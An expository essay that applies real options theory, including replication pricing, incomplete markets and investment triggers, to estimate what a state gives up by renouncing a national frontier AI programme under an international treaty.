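# Real options theory applied to renouncing strategic technology programmes

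## What an option is, and what a state gives up when it renounces a programme

Real options theory is a branch of financial economics that puts a value on the freedom to decide later. Economists developed it for firms that could build a factory or drill an oil field at once, or wait until they knew more about prices and costs. Governments have the same kind of freedom over large technology programmes. A government with no national programme to train frontier AI models (models as capable as the best in the world) can still launch one in three years if events make it worthwhile. A renunciation is a binding undertaking not to pursue such a programme. A government that makes one gives up the right to reconsider, as well as whatever the programme would have earned if begun today.

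The size of that loss affects whether states will sign a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that a share in AI resources and technology could draw in states that are not at the forefront of development. The share they would want depends on what they think they are giving up. An estimate of that loss will usually be too low if it counts only the profit they currently expect from a programme.

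### From shares to projects

A call option on a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share later at a price agreed now, called the exercise price. Krainer (1998) explains in *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* that the option can never be worth less than zero, because the holder can ignore it if the share trades below the exercise price. He also explains that a riskier share makes the option more valuable for the same reason. Suppose the exercise price is 100. If the share will end at either 120 or 80, the holder gains 20 or nothing. If it will end at either 150 or 50, its average is still 100, but the holder gains 50 or nothing. Volatility is how widely the value may move over a given time.

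A real option is the same kind of right applied to a project. Its holder may start, expand, delay, stop or resume the project at a later date, but has no duty to do so. The project replaces the share as what economists call the underlying, and its uncertain value replaces the share price. The exercise cost is what the holder must pay to use the right, such as the cost of building a factory.

Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, treat an opportunity as an option only if the holder has a claim on it and is free to decline it. The claim may come from a contract, a patent or know-how that others lack. By that definition, many states may hold fewer options than they suppose. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes "sovereign AI" as a budget line across most of the G20, but counts only a handful of countries with the computing power, data, talent and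 capital to build competitive frontier models. If a state far outside that group renounces a frontier programme, it gives up something it could hardly have used.

### Why the right to decide later has value

Irreversibility is the degree to which a decision cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which can make only steel. When demand for steel falls, the plant's resale price falls too, and the owner cannot get the money back. The definition has to be a matter of degree because, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, time runs one way, so every loss is in some sense irreversible. An AI programme is a mixed case, because a government can put its chips to other uses but cannot recover what it spent on electricity and salaries for a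 training run.

The following example is illustrative, and the figures stand for no real programme. A national programme costs 130. It will prove to be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chance, and the state will find out which before long. If the state starts now, it can expect

½ × 180 + ½ × 60 − 130 = −10.

If it waits for the news and starts only in the good case, it can expect

½ × (180 − 130) + ½ × 0 = 25.

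A state that promises never to build gives up 25, although the programme is not worth starting today. An ordinary appraisal would cover only the first line and reject the programme. A minister who read only that appraisal might conclude that the promise costs the country nothing, or even saves it 10.

In the example, the right is worth 25 because the programme's value is uncertain, the state cannot recover all its spending, and it can learn something by waiting. If the programme were certain to be worth 120, the state would never start it and the right would be worth nothing. If the state could recover its whole 130 on bad news, it could start at once and still expect 25, so it would gain nothing by waiting. If no news were going to arrive, the state would face the same expected loss of 10 next year. The policy briefing *Real Options Analysis* lists the ability to learn by waiting as a condition,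 alongside irreversibility and some freedom over timing.

Greater volatility makes the right more valuable, as it does for an option on a share. The right is worth 35 if the two outcomes are 200 and 40, but only 5 if they are 140 and 100. The average outcome is 120 in every version, so the ordinary appraisal always gives −10.

Waiting also has a cost, because a project earns nothing until it is built. The briefing gives the example of an investment that returns an expected €25 million if made now and €37.5 million if made after the uncertainty clears. At a discount rate of 7%, the later return is worth €30.6 million today if the wait is three years, so the investor should still wait. If the wait is eight years, it is worth only €22 million, and the investor should go ahead now. Eight years at the same rate would reduce the 25 in the state's example to about 15, but the state would still prefer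 to wait because its alternative is a programme that loses money.

Pindyck's example of a widget factory shows the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the right to build. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chance. With interest at 10%, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Waiting therefore adds $86, but a firm that signed away its right to build would lose the full $386. Likewise, a state that renounces a programme already worth starting loses both the programme's present worth and whatever waiting would add to it. In the 130 example, the two values are both 25 because the programme's present worth is negative and the state would not have started it anyway.

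Authors also use "option value" for different quantities. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) follows the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck in defining it as the best result available with waiting and learning, minus the best result available if the choice were now or never. For the state, that is 25 − 0 = 25. *Real Options*, an essay on investment in telecommunications, defines a project's full value as its ordinary net present value plus the value of its options. The state's full value of 25 is then −10 plus 35, so the option value is 35. The state loses 25 under either definition, but a reader who compares published option values needs to check which definition each one follows.

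The example assumes, questionably, that the state can learn whether the programme is worth 180 or 60 without building anything. Trigeorgis and Reuer distinguish uncertainty that resolves by itself, such as uncertainty about market demand, from uncertainty that resolves only for those who invest. AI involves both. A government can watch other countries to see whether frontier models raise economic growth, but it cannot learn this way whether its own engineers and ministries could run a programme. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies adopting AI, similarly finds that waiting keeps a firm flexible but builds no capability inside it, whereas a small pilot lets it learn and leaves the larger decision open. A state that only waits may therefore hold a right worth less than 25.

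### Where the theory came from

The theory has two roots, one of them financial. In *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, Black and Scholes (1973) derived a formula for the price of an option from the principle that nobody should be able to make a sure profit by combining options with the underlying shares. Robert Merton published his own treatment in the same year. *SBE Nuggets*, a US National Science Foundation summary, lists the formula's five inputs: the value of the share, the exercise price, the time to expiry, the risk-free interest rate and the variability of the share price. The method replicates the option's payoff using assets that people already trade.

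Stewart Myers extended the idea from shares to projects while studying why firms do not borrow as much as they can. In *The Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976), he split the market value of a firm into assets already in place and opportunities to invest later. Because the firm may decline those opportunities, Myers treated them as call options on real assets, with the future investment as the exercise price. The version published in 1977 introduced the term "real options". In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out when a firm should invest and found that, under quite ordinary assumptions, it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

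The theory's other root is in environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered developments that permanently destroy a natural asset while its value is still unknown. They concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value a reversible choice has because the decision-maker expects to learn more before the next decision. According to Traeger, the environmental and financial strands developed independently until Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book brought the financial version to a broad audience. Quasi-option value and the financial measure of option value are related but not identical.

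The environmental strand of real options theory shows that the theory does not necessarily favour keeping an AI programme open. The irreversible act in Pindyck's factory example is building, whereas in a renunciation it is promising not to build. But building a dangerous technology may also be irreversible. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes the same difficulty with climate policy, where neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate that existed before the warming can be recovered. Delaying the cuts avoids spending that may prove unnecessary, but it risks warming that cannot be undone. The figure of 25 includes only what the renouncing state forgoes, and leaves out any harm the renunciation might prevent.

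### The parts of the option in a frontier AI programme

| Part of the option | For a share | For a national frontier AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying | The share | What the programme would be worth to the state, in economic gain and in security |
| Exercise cost | The price in the contract | The cost of carrying out the programme, or of resuming it after a halt |
| Volatility | How widely the share price may move | How widely the programme's worth may move as models improve and rivals act |
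| Expiry | The date in the contract | No fixed date; a rival's lead or the loss of chip supplies may end the right |
| Holder | Whoever owns the contract | The government, alone or with partners, so far as it commands the means |

The last two rows fit worst. Trigeorgis and Reuer note that a real option often has no clear expiry, because a competitor may enter without warning and take the opportunity. They add that when several firms share an opportunity, the first to act can reduce what is left for the others. No contract protects a government's chance to build frontier AI from the actions of the United States, China or a private laboratory.

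It is also not always obvious who holds the right. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" pool their infrastructure and research to reach the frontier together. Each member would then hold part of a right that none could use alone, and if one member renounced its part, the others' parts could lose value. Private companies can hold such rights too. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would commit each party to prohibit and prevent the development of artificial superintelligence anywhere within its borders and jurisdiction. A government that signed would give up its companies' opportunities as well as its own, and should count both.

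### Not starting, stopping, and promising never to resume

A state that does not start a programme has given up nothing. It still holds the option, like an investor who has not exercised a call option. In the illustrative example, it still has its 25.

When a state stops a programme it has already begun, the value of its right to resume depends on what survives the halt. Suppose it has spent 65 of the 130 when it stops to wait for news. If it can resume for the remaining 65, the right is worth ½ × (180 − 65) = 57.5. The bad case adds nothing, because the state would not pay 65 to finish something worth 60. If staff leave and equipment ages until resuming costs the full 130 again, the right is worth 25, the same as if the state had never begun.

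A state that promises never to resume its programme gives up the right to do so, whatever the condition of its laboratories. That right is worth 57.5 if the programme is fresh and 25 if it has decayed, so a state that lets its programme run down before signing gives up less by signing, because it has already lost the difference. The state also gives up less than the full value if it may withdraw from the treaty, or if the treaty lapses when certain conditions are met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses those conditions. A treaty that lapses in this way is closer to a long halt than to a renunciation.

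The history of nuclear weapons shows how much these acts can differ. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, asks why numerous states began to develop nuclear weapons, or seriously considered it, but never acquired them. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 10 states that have obtained nuclear weapons and 32 that have at some time had "latent capacity", meaning a working plant to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. A count of weapons would not distinguish a latent state without weapons from a state that had never owned a centrifuge, although the latent state could exercise its option at a much lower cost.

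### Rival views of the value

Economists who accept the reasoning so far disagree about how to calculate an option's value, and some doubt that it can be calculated. Analysts who follow Black and Scholes derive it from market prices, which requires traded assets that move with the project. Where no such assets exist, Pindyck uses a decision tree to compare the expected value of each strategy, much as in the example above, so the answer depends on someone's estimates of the probabilities. Environmental economists focus on what a decision-maker expects to learn before the next choice. Game theorists object that all these methods treat the state as if it were acting alone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that waiting has almost no value in a winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence where a catastrophe would strike winner and loser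 alike. The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal go further and question the analogy with options itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* reports their argument that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the holder has a credible right, a limit on possible losses and a meaningful choice to make later, and a government may lack any of these.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published real-options valuation of a state's renunciation of frontier AI. Tan's model comes closest, but it concerns when rivals deploy a system, not what one of them loses by promising never to build it. Tan cites Wim Naudé and Thomas Gries (2022), who treat artificial general intelligence as an irreversible investment under uncertainty whose timing a single actor chooses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out the conditions under which a later pause in AI development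 protects better than an earlier one, and measures that protection by the probability of catastrophe. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of AI sovereignty, uses "retained option value" to describe whether a country still has a workable alternative to its present systems, but does not estimate that value.

The valuations that do include prices are of companies. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) adds the value of a firm's AI options to that of its ordinary cash flows, and allows a buyer and a seller to value the same options differently because each would combine them with different customers and data. States would also value the same options differently. A country with its own chip industry and a large defence budget could do more with a frontier programme than a country with neither, so it would give up more if both signed the same treaty.

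## Pricing the option from market prices

The figure of 25 depended on the state's belief that its programme had an even chance of success. A finance ministry that put the chance at one in five would have valued the same right at 10, and a technology ministry that put it at four in five would have valued it at 40. Analysts who follow Black and Scholes try to avoid this dispute by valuing the right at what it would cost to buy the same payoffs in the financial markets.

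Pricing an option from market prices relies on the law of one price. Copeland and Keenan (1998), writing in *The McKinsey Quarterly*, explain that two investments with the same uncertain payoffs must cost the same, because traders could otherwise make a sure profit from the difference. To apply this to a project, an analyst needs a twin security, a traded asset whose price moves with the project's value. In Lenos Trigeorgis's example of an oil project in *Real Options*, the twin is either oil itself or the shares of a similar oil company. For a frontier AI programme, the nearest candidates are shares in listed AI companies, which may be poor twins.

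### Copying the payoff with a share and a loan

This illustrative example uses the same programme as before, which costs 130 and will prove to be worth either 180 or 60. A twin security costs 100 today and will be worth the same as the programme in either case. The state can borrow and lend without interest.

The right to build later pays 50 in the good case (180 − 130) and nothing in the bad case. The state can get exactly those payoffs by buying some of the twin security, partly with borrowed money. If it buys *h* units and borrows *b*, it needs

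180*h* − *b* = 50 in the good case, and

60*h* − *b* = 0 in the bad case.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 120*h* = 50, so *h* is 0.417 and *b* is 25. The holding costs 41.7, of which the state borrows 25 and pays 16.7 itself. In the good case it sells the holding for 75, repays the 25 and keeps 50. In the bad case it sells for 25, repays the loan and keeps nothing.

The right to build is therefore worth 16.7, not 25. If another government paid the state 25 for a promise never to build, the state could spend 16.7 on the portfolio, receive the same payoffs as before and keep 8.3. If the other government offered only 10, the state would be 6.7 short of the portfolio's price. A payment of 16.7 would compensate it exactly, so far as the programme's benefits can be counted in money.

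### Why the state's own probabilities drop out

The calculation does not use the chance of success because the portfolio has the same value as the right in both cases. Trigeorgis makes the same point about his oil project and adds that the answer does not depend on investors' attitudes to risk either.

A minister's confidence that the programme would succeed does not raise the payment the state needs in exchange for the right to build. If the minister puts the chance of the good case at four in five, the right will pay 40 on average, and a price of 16.7 will look far too low. But on the same view the twin security is also a bargain, because it costs 100 and will be worth 156 on average. The state can act on its optimism by buying the twin security, whether or not it keeps the right.

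Other people's beliefs affect the option's value through the price of the twin. With even odds, the twin will be worth 120 on average but costs 100 today, so investors expect a 20% return for bearing its risk. Arnold and Shockley (2010), in *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance*, treat money received in an economic boom and money received in a slump as two different goods, each with its own price. Here, one unit of money payable only in the good case costs one third today, and one unit payable only in the bad case costs two thirds. At those prices the twin costs 180 × ⅓ + 60 × ⅔ = 100, and the right to build costs 50 × ⅓ = 16.7.

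Economists call the one third and two thirds risk-neutral probabilities. They are the odds at which an investor who did not mind risk would be willing to pay today's prices. Risk-neutral pricing uses them in place of anyone's real estimates. With no interest, the risk-neutral probability of the good case is

(100 − 60) ÷ (180 − 60) = ⅓.

If the twin cost 120, the same formula would give one half and the right would be worth 25. So the earlier figure of 25 is the correct market value if investors demand no reward for bearing this risk.

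Keeping the even odds and discounting the 25 at the 20% that investors expect from the twin gives 20.8, which is still too high because the right is riskier than the twin. Someone who buys the right for 16.7 receives 25 on average, an expected return of 50%. Trigeorgis finds the same error in his example, where the oil project costs 104 to start at once and interest is 8%. Starting at once loses 4, but a one-year lease that lets the company wait makes the opportunity worth 25.07. A decision tree with a constant 20% discount rate overvalues it at 28.20.

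The error can be much larger. Copeland and Keenan used a decision tree with a single discount rate to price options on shares, for which the correct prices are known. The tree overvalued an option to buy by 140% and undervalued an option to sell by 58%. To price the option to buy correctly, they would have needed discount rates from 21% to 232% in different parts of the tree. Few ministries could defend such rates if they had to choose them themselves, which is the best practical argument for market-based pricing.

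### When no twin security exists

Most projects have no traded twin. Thomas Copeland and Vladimir Antikarov accept this in their article *Real Options* (2005) and propose a substitute. An analyst first estimates the project's value as if its managers could never change course. The analyst then estimates how much that value may vary, draws the possible values as a tree, and prices the options on the tree as though the project itself were a traded security. Copeland and Antikarov call this assumption the "marketed asset disclaimer". In an earlier textbook, Copeland and two colleagues support using the project itself by asking, "what has better correlation with the project than the project itself?"

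In the illustrative programme, the state's analysts would start from even odds and an average value of 120. They might find that investors in comparable companies expect a return of 20% a year, and so estimate the programme's present value at 120 ÷ 1.2 = 100. The rest of the calculation is the same as before, and the right is again worth 16.7.

However, the calculation now depends on the state's own probabilities again. If the analysts think the good case has a 60% chance, the average value is 132, the present value is 110 and the option is worth 20.8. At 80%, the option is worth 29.2. With a real twin, the analysts' opinions would not have mattered, because the market would have supplied the value of 100. Under Copeland and Antikarov's assumption, the option's price is consistent with the analysts' estimate of the programme, but that estimate may be wrong.

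Arnold and Shockley offer the strongest defence of the assumption. A ministry that discounts a programme's expected benefits to a present value is already estimating what the programme would sell for if someone could sell it. It takes the discount rate from traded companies with similar risks. A critic who rejects option pricing because the programme has no market price should reject the discounted value for the same reason.

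They support this with an example in which the two methods give the same answer. One security costs 10 and pays 20 in a boom and 5 in a slump. A second costs 9 and pays 10 in either case. A third pays 30 in a boom and nothing in a slump, which is what an investor gets by buying two of the first and selling one of the second. The third must therefore cost 2 × 10 − 9 = 11. If a boom and a slump are equally likely, the third security's average payoff is 15, and discounting that at 36.36% also gives 11. The difficulty with discounting is that the analyst must know the 36.36% beforehand.

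The defence is sound against a ministry that uses one method and objects to the other, but it does not show that either is right for a given programme. Arnold and Shockley require that existing securities can reproduce the new project's payoffs and that the project is too small to change total consumption noticeably. The second condition is hard to accept for a programme whose supporters expect it to raise national income.

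Adam Borison of Stanford University shows how much the choice of inputs matters in a 2003 critique also titled *Real Options Analysis*. He valued a two-year option to acquire and develop one natural gas field for $175 million. Using the share price of a listed gas company as the twin, he got $19 million. With industry rules of thumb for the field's value and volatility, he got $71 million, and with Copeland and Antikarov's procedure, $113 million. If the option were priced at $20 million, the company should do nothing under the first method, buy the option under the second, and acquire the field at once under the third. Borison notes that Copeland and Antikarov's procedure would be the same for a coin flip, which has no twin, as for IBM shares, which do. For a government, the procedure is probably best used to check that an option value agrees with an existing appraisal, though it cannot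 correct that appraisal.

### When the right has no expiry date

In the example, the news arrives on a single date, whereas McDonald and Siegel's model in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* covers a programme whose value keeps changing. They assume that the option never expires and that the programme's value changes by random percentages with constant volatility. In the version published in 1986, they also assume that investors are well diversified and value the option by the risk it adds to their other holdings.

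They present the model as suitable for governments too. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park, which would permanently damage the park's ecology. A government cannot sell the canal's benefits to the public as shares, so they value the canal at the analysts' best estimate of the gain in social welfare, adjusted for risk.

Let *V* be what the programme would be worth if started today and *I* its exercise cost. The state picks a trigger value *V*\* and starts when *V* first reaches it. At that moment it gains *V*\* − *I*. One unit of money payable at that moment is worth (*V*/*V*\*)^β today, so the right is worth

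(*V*\* − *I*) × (*V*/*V*\*)^β.

A higher trigger increases the eventual gain but delays it. The right is worth most when

*V*\* = β/(β − 1) × *I*.

The number β depends on three quantities:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the yearly interest rate on a riskless loan, σ is the yearly volatility of the programme's value, and δ is the payout rate, which measures the yearly cost of delay. While the state waits, a 1% rise in the programme's value raises the value of the right by about β%.

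Suppose r and δ are both 4% and volatility is 20%. The terms in r − δ vanish and 2r/σ² is 0.08 ÷ 0.04 = 2, so β is ½ + √2.25 = 2. The state should start only when the programme is worth at least twice its cost. If volatility is 40%, β falls to 1.37 and the programme must be worth at least 3.7 times its cost.

Now suppose the programme is worth exactly what it costs. An ordinary appraisal gives a net value of zero, but the right is worth 0.25 of the cost at 20% volatility and 0.45 at 40%. For a programme costing €100 billion, the state would give up €25 billion or €45 billion respectively. Doubling volatility nearly doubles the price of renunciation, so errors in estimating volatility matter a great deal. They matter proportionally more if the programme is currently worth only half its cost, because the right is then worth 0.06 of the cost at 20% volatility and 0.18 at 40%, almost three times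 as much.

These comparisons hold the payout rate, δ, fixed. McDonald and Siegel warn that greater volatility can reduce the value of the right when the project tends to do well when the rest of the economy does. Investors then demand a higher return, and if the programme's expected growth has not changed, δ rises. Suppose they want 4 percentage points above the riskless rate at 20% volatility and 8 points at 40%. Then δ rises from 4% to 8%, and the right in the example increases only from 0.25 to 0.30 of the cost. If they want 8 points and then 16, δ rises from 4% to 12% and the right falls from 0.25 to 0.22. Renouncing a more uncertain technology therefore does not always mean giving up a more valuable right.

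### The cost of delay

The payout rate, δ, is named after dividends. The holder of an option on a share does not receive the share's dividends, just as a state that has not started its programme does not receive the programme's benefits. δ is the return investors would require from an asset as risky as the programme, minus the rate at which the programme's value is expected to grow. If investors would require 5% a year and the programme's value is expected to fall by 5% a year, δ is 10%.

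For a fast-moving technology, δ is likely to be high. McDonald and Siegel describe an innovator whose product others can copy after a lag, so the available profits disappear over time. A national AI programme designed around today's models could lose value in a similar way while its government waits. The table gives illustrative results for a programme worth exactly its cost, with r at 4%.

| Payout rate δ | Trigger at 20% volatility | Value of the right at 20% volatility | Trigger at 40% volatility | Value of the right at 40% volatility |
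|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 × cost | 0.25 of cost | 3.7 × cost | 0.45 of cost |
| 10% | 1.3 × cost | 0.09 of cost | 2.0 × cost | 0.25 of cost |
| 20% | 1.1 × cost | 0.04 of cost | 1.5 × cost | 0.14 of cost |

Raising δ from 4% to 10% cancels the effect of doubling volatility. A government that demands heavy compensation for renouncing AI because AI is so uncertain should therefore also say how quickly it expects its opportunity to lose value. If δ were zero, the state would lose nothing by waiting and would never start, however valuable the programme became.

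The opportunity may also disappear all at once. McDonald and Siegel consider an innovator whose product becomes worthless because someone else releases a cheaper or more sophisticated one. They find that a greater chance of such an event has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the case with 20% volatility and both rates at 4%, an average of one such event every ten years lowers the trigger from 2 times cost to about 1.5, and the value of the right from 0.25 of the cost to 0.14. This assumes that the programme's value otherwise shows no tendency to rise or fall.

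## Missing markets and the limits of market pricing

The price of 16.7 for the right to build depended on the programme having only two possible outcomes and the state having two assets to trade, a twin security and a loan. Economists call a market complete when traders can reproduce every possible payoff by combining traded assets, and say that these assets "span" the risks. An incomplete market has too few assets for this, so prices determine only a range of possible values. Smith and McCardle (1998), in *Valuing Oil Properties*, consider completeness a reasonable assumption for options on shares but an unrealistic one for most real projects. An oil company can protect itself against a fall in the oil price by trading futures, but no security pays out when one particular field produces less than expected.

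### What replication requires

Replication requires a traded asset for every source of risk in the project. The value of a national AI programme depends partly on what businesses will pay for AI, and the share prices of AI companies reflect that to some extent. It also depends on whether the country's own engineers can train a competitive model, whether other governments will let the country buy chips, and whether it will ever need a model that no foreign power can switch off. No security pays out on such events for a particular country.

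The state must also be free to buy the twin and to sell it short. A short seller borrows a security, sells it, and buys it back later to return it. Short selling could let the state turn its right into cash without renouncing anything. In the illustrative example, it would reverse the earlier portfolio by selling 0.417 units of the twin short for 41.7, lending 25 and spending the remaining 16.7. In either case, the right and the loan repayment would together exactly cover the cost of buying the units back.

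Short selling therefore sets a minimum price for a renunciation. A finance ministry that gives the programme a one-in-five chance of success expects only 10 from the right, but it should still refuse any payment below 16.7, because it could raise that much in the market. Without short selling, it might accept 10. Few governments would want to bet publicly against a leading AI company of their own or an ally's, so this minimum is probably weak in practice.

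Finally, the state's purchases must be too small to move prices. If the example's units are billions of dollars, the portfolio contains $41.7 billion of the twin. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The state would need to buy about half that amount of the twin. If its buying raised the twin's price from 100 to 110, the portfolio would cost 20.8 instead of 16.7, a quarter more.

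A treaty could move prices even if the state never traded. An agreement that halted frontier development everywhere would presumably reduce the value of frontier AI companies. A state that had given up its programme and spent the compensation on their shares would then lose much of that money.

### Adding a middle outcome

Suppose the programme and its twin may also turn out to be worth 100. The state would not pay 130 for something worth 100, so the right pays nothing in this middle case. The portfolio from the earlier example still pays 50 in the good case and nothing in the bad case, but in the middle case it pays 41.7 − 25 = 16.7. No combination of the twin and a loan matches all three payoffs.

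Let *g*, *m* and *b* be today's prices for one unit of money payable only in the good, middle or bad case. Without interest they must add up to 1, and they must also give the twin its price of 100:

*g* + *m* + *b* = 1

180*g* + 100*m* + 60*b* = 100.

Subtracting 100 times the first line from the second gives 80*g* = 40*b*, so *b* is 2*g* and *m* is 1 − 3*g*. None of the three can be negative, so *g* lies between 0 and ⅓. The right is worth 50*g*, or between 0 and 16.7.

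At any price above 16.7, a trader could sell the right, buy the portfolio and be sure of a profit. Arbitrage sets no similar lower limit above zero. The twin costs exactly what it will be worth in the middle case, so any portfolio that never pays more than the right does must cost nothing or less. The earlier answer of 16.7 is now the top of the range, and a government that wanted to buy the state's renunciation cheaply could use the same prices to justify a figure near zero.

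One more traded asset would determine the value of the right. If a security that pays 1 only in the middle case costs 0.4, then *m* is 0.4, *g* is 0.2 and the right is worth 10.

### A security benefit that no asset tracks

The range becomes much wider if the programme also matters for national security. Suppose a national model would be worth an extra 200 to the state in a crisis, and the twin's price is the same whether or not a crisis occurs. In a crisis, the state would build in all three market cases, and the right's payoff would be 250, 170 or 130. Without a crisis, the payoff would be 50 or zero, as before.

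The twin's price contains no information about the likelihood or cost of a crisis, so it is consistent with any value for the right between 0 and 170. The upper limit is the cost of a portfolio that covers every crisis payoff, made up of one unit of the twin and 70 in cash. This limit rises one for one with the benefit in a crisis, which the state has to estimate itself. If the benefit is 1,000 instead of 200, the limit is 970. A government that cannot say how much its security might be worth therefore gets no upper limit from the market.

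### A closely correlated asset

Market prices may not determine, even roughly, the value of an option on an untraded asset, even when a nearly identical asset is traded. Hubalek and Schachermayer (1999) prove this in *The Limitations of No-Arbitrage Arguments for Real Options*, a working paper published as an article in 2001. They consider an option to buy an untraded brand of crude oil when a similar brand is traded. The two prices change by random percentages, with a correlation close to 1 but not equal to it. Any positive price for the option is then compatible with the rule that nobody can make a sure profit.

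The explanation is the small part of the untraded brand's movement that is independent of the traded brand's. In risk-neutral pricing, the traded brand's market price determines the growth rate an analyst must assume for it, but nothing determines the rate for the untraded brand. An analyst can therefore justify an enormous price for the option by assuming very fast growth, or a price near zero by assuming a steep decline.

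Hubalek and Schachermayer call this economically absurd, since nobody would pay ten times the price of the oil for an option to buy it. They conclude that pricing real options this way also requires beliefs and preferences. The same caution applies to Tan's use of risk-neutral pricing for artificial general intelligence. But the result depends on an oil price that can rise without limit. In the example without a security benefit, the right can never pay more than 50, so its price could not exceed 50, however poor the twin.

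Trading a correlated asset can still reduce risk. In a simplified case where neither price tends to rise or fall, Hubalek and Schachermayer find that the best trading strategy leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the option's variance, where ρ is the correlation. The standard deviation, which measures the typical error, falls by a smaller proportion.

| Correlation with the traded asset | Variance left after the best hedge | Typical error left |
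|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |

Trading the substitute as though it were the real asset leaves more variance than the best strategy, and almost twice as much when the correlation between the two is close to 1.

### Separating market risks from private risks

Smith and Nau (1995), in *Valuing Risky Projects*, address incomplete markets by combining option pricing with decision analysis, which values a project using the holder's own probabilities and attitude to risk. They show that the two methods must agree when analysts apply both correctly. Smith and McCardle later used the combined method on an oil property in west Texas. They classed the oil price as a market risk, which the holder can hedge fully by trading, and the field's production rate as a private risk, which the holder cannot fully hedge.

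In an illustrative AI programme, the original two market cases still apply, but there is also a private risk that the state's engineers cannot build a working model. They have a 60% chance of success, and the state will learn the result before it pays the 130. If they fail, the right pays nothing.

The analyst first averages over the private risk within each market case. In the good case the right pays 50 with a probability of 60%, or 30 on average, and in the bad case it pays nothing. The analyst then applies the market's prices, ⅓ for the good case and ⅔ for the bad, so the right is worth ⅓ × 30 = 10. If the example included interest, the analyst would then discount this value at the riskless rate.

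A state that dislikes risk would replace the 30 with its certainty equivalent, the sure sum that it considers just as good as the gamble. Smith and McCardle calculate this as

−*R* × ln(average of e^(−*v*/*R*)),

where *v* is the payoff and *R* is the holder's risk tolerance. Roughly speaking, *R* is the largest amount for which the holder would accept an even chance of winning *R* or losing half of it. If *R* is 50, the certainty equivalent is 23.8 and the right is worth 7.9. If *R* is 500, the right is worth 9.8, almost the same as for a state that does not mind risk at all.

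With this method, ministries no longer have to agree on the prospects of the AI industry, because the twin's price already reflects them. They may still disagree about the engineers' chance of success. A ministry that puts it at 30% would value the right at 5, and one that puts it at 90% would value the right at 15.

Smith and McCardle assume that the holder's private information does not help predict future security prices. This condition of the method fits governments badly. A government secretly preparing to sign a treaty to halt frontier AI knows something important about the future price of AI shares, so it can hardly treat today's price as the best available estimate.

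*Much Ado About Options* (Smith, 1999) gives a simpler rule for practitioners, which is to use whatever hedges exist, adjust for those risks at market prices, and value everything else at its average, discounted at the riskless rate. Smith also points out that finance theorists use "value" to mean what an asset would sell for, whereas decision analysts use it to mean what the asset is worth to its holder. A state considering a treaty needs the second figure, since it cannot sell its right to build on any market. Grasselli (2011) likewise includes the investor's own attitude to risk in the valuation when no traded asset moves exactly with the project.

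### Whose attitude to risk should count

A firm can ask its owners how much risk they will tolerate, but it is less clear whom a state should ask. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that for many public projects it doesn't matter whose risk tolerance the state uses. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes their claim that when the public bears a project's risks, "the total cost of risk bearing is insignificant". The government should then value the project at its average payoff.

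Their argument depends on spreading the risk over many people. Suppose a programme is equally likely to gain or lose €60 billion, and the government divides the result equally among 60 million citizens, so that each gains or loses €1,000. If each has a risk tolerance of €50,000, the cost of bearing this risk is about the variance divided by twice the tolerance, or €10 per person. The total is €600 million, or 1% of the amount at stake. With 600 million citizens, each would gain or lose €100, at a cost of 10 cents per person and €60 million in total. Gallagher and Snow stress that this fall in the total is the decisive step, since a small cost per person could still add up to a large sum.

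The result changes if the programme does well when citizens are doing well. Suppose each citizen's income rises by €5,000 when the programme gains and falls by €5,000 when it loses. The programme then adds about €110 to each citizen's cost of risk, or €6.6 billion in total. With 600 million citizens the total is still about €6.1 billion, so spreading the risk across more people reduces its total cost only slightly.

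Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, quotes Arrow and Lind's own condition that a project's returns must be independent of the rest of national income. A frontier AI programme would probably not meet this condition, because its supporters expect AI to affect the whole economy.

Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, raise further objections. The theorem depends on each person's share shrinking as the population grows, but a larger population does not leave each citizen with less of a public good such as national security. They also note that some gains and losses fall on small groups. If a programme failed, the region that had built its industry around the data centres would lose far more than the average taxpayer. Taxes can also link a project's returns to people's incomes even when the two were originally independent. Foldes and Rees conclude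 that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances, and their objections seem decisive for a frontier AI programme.

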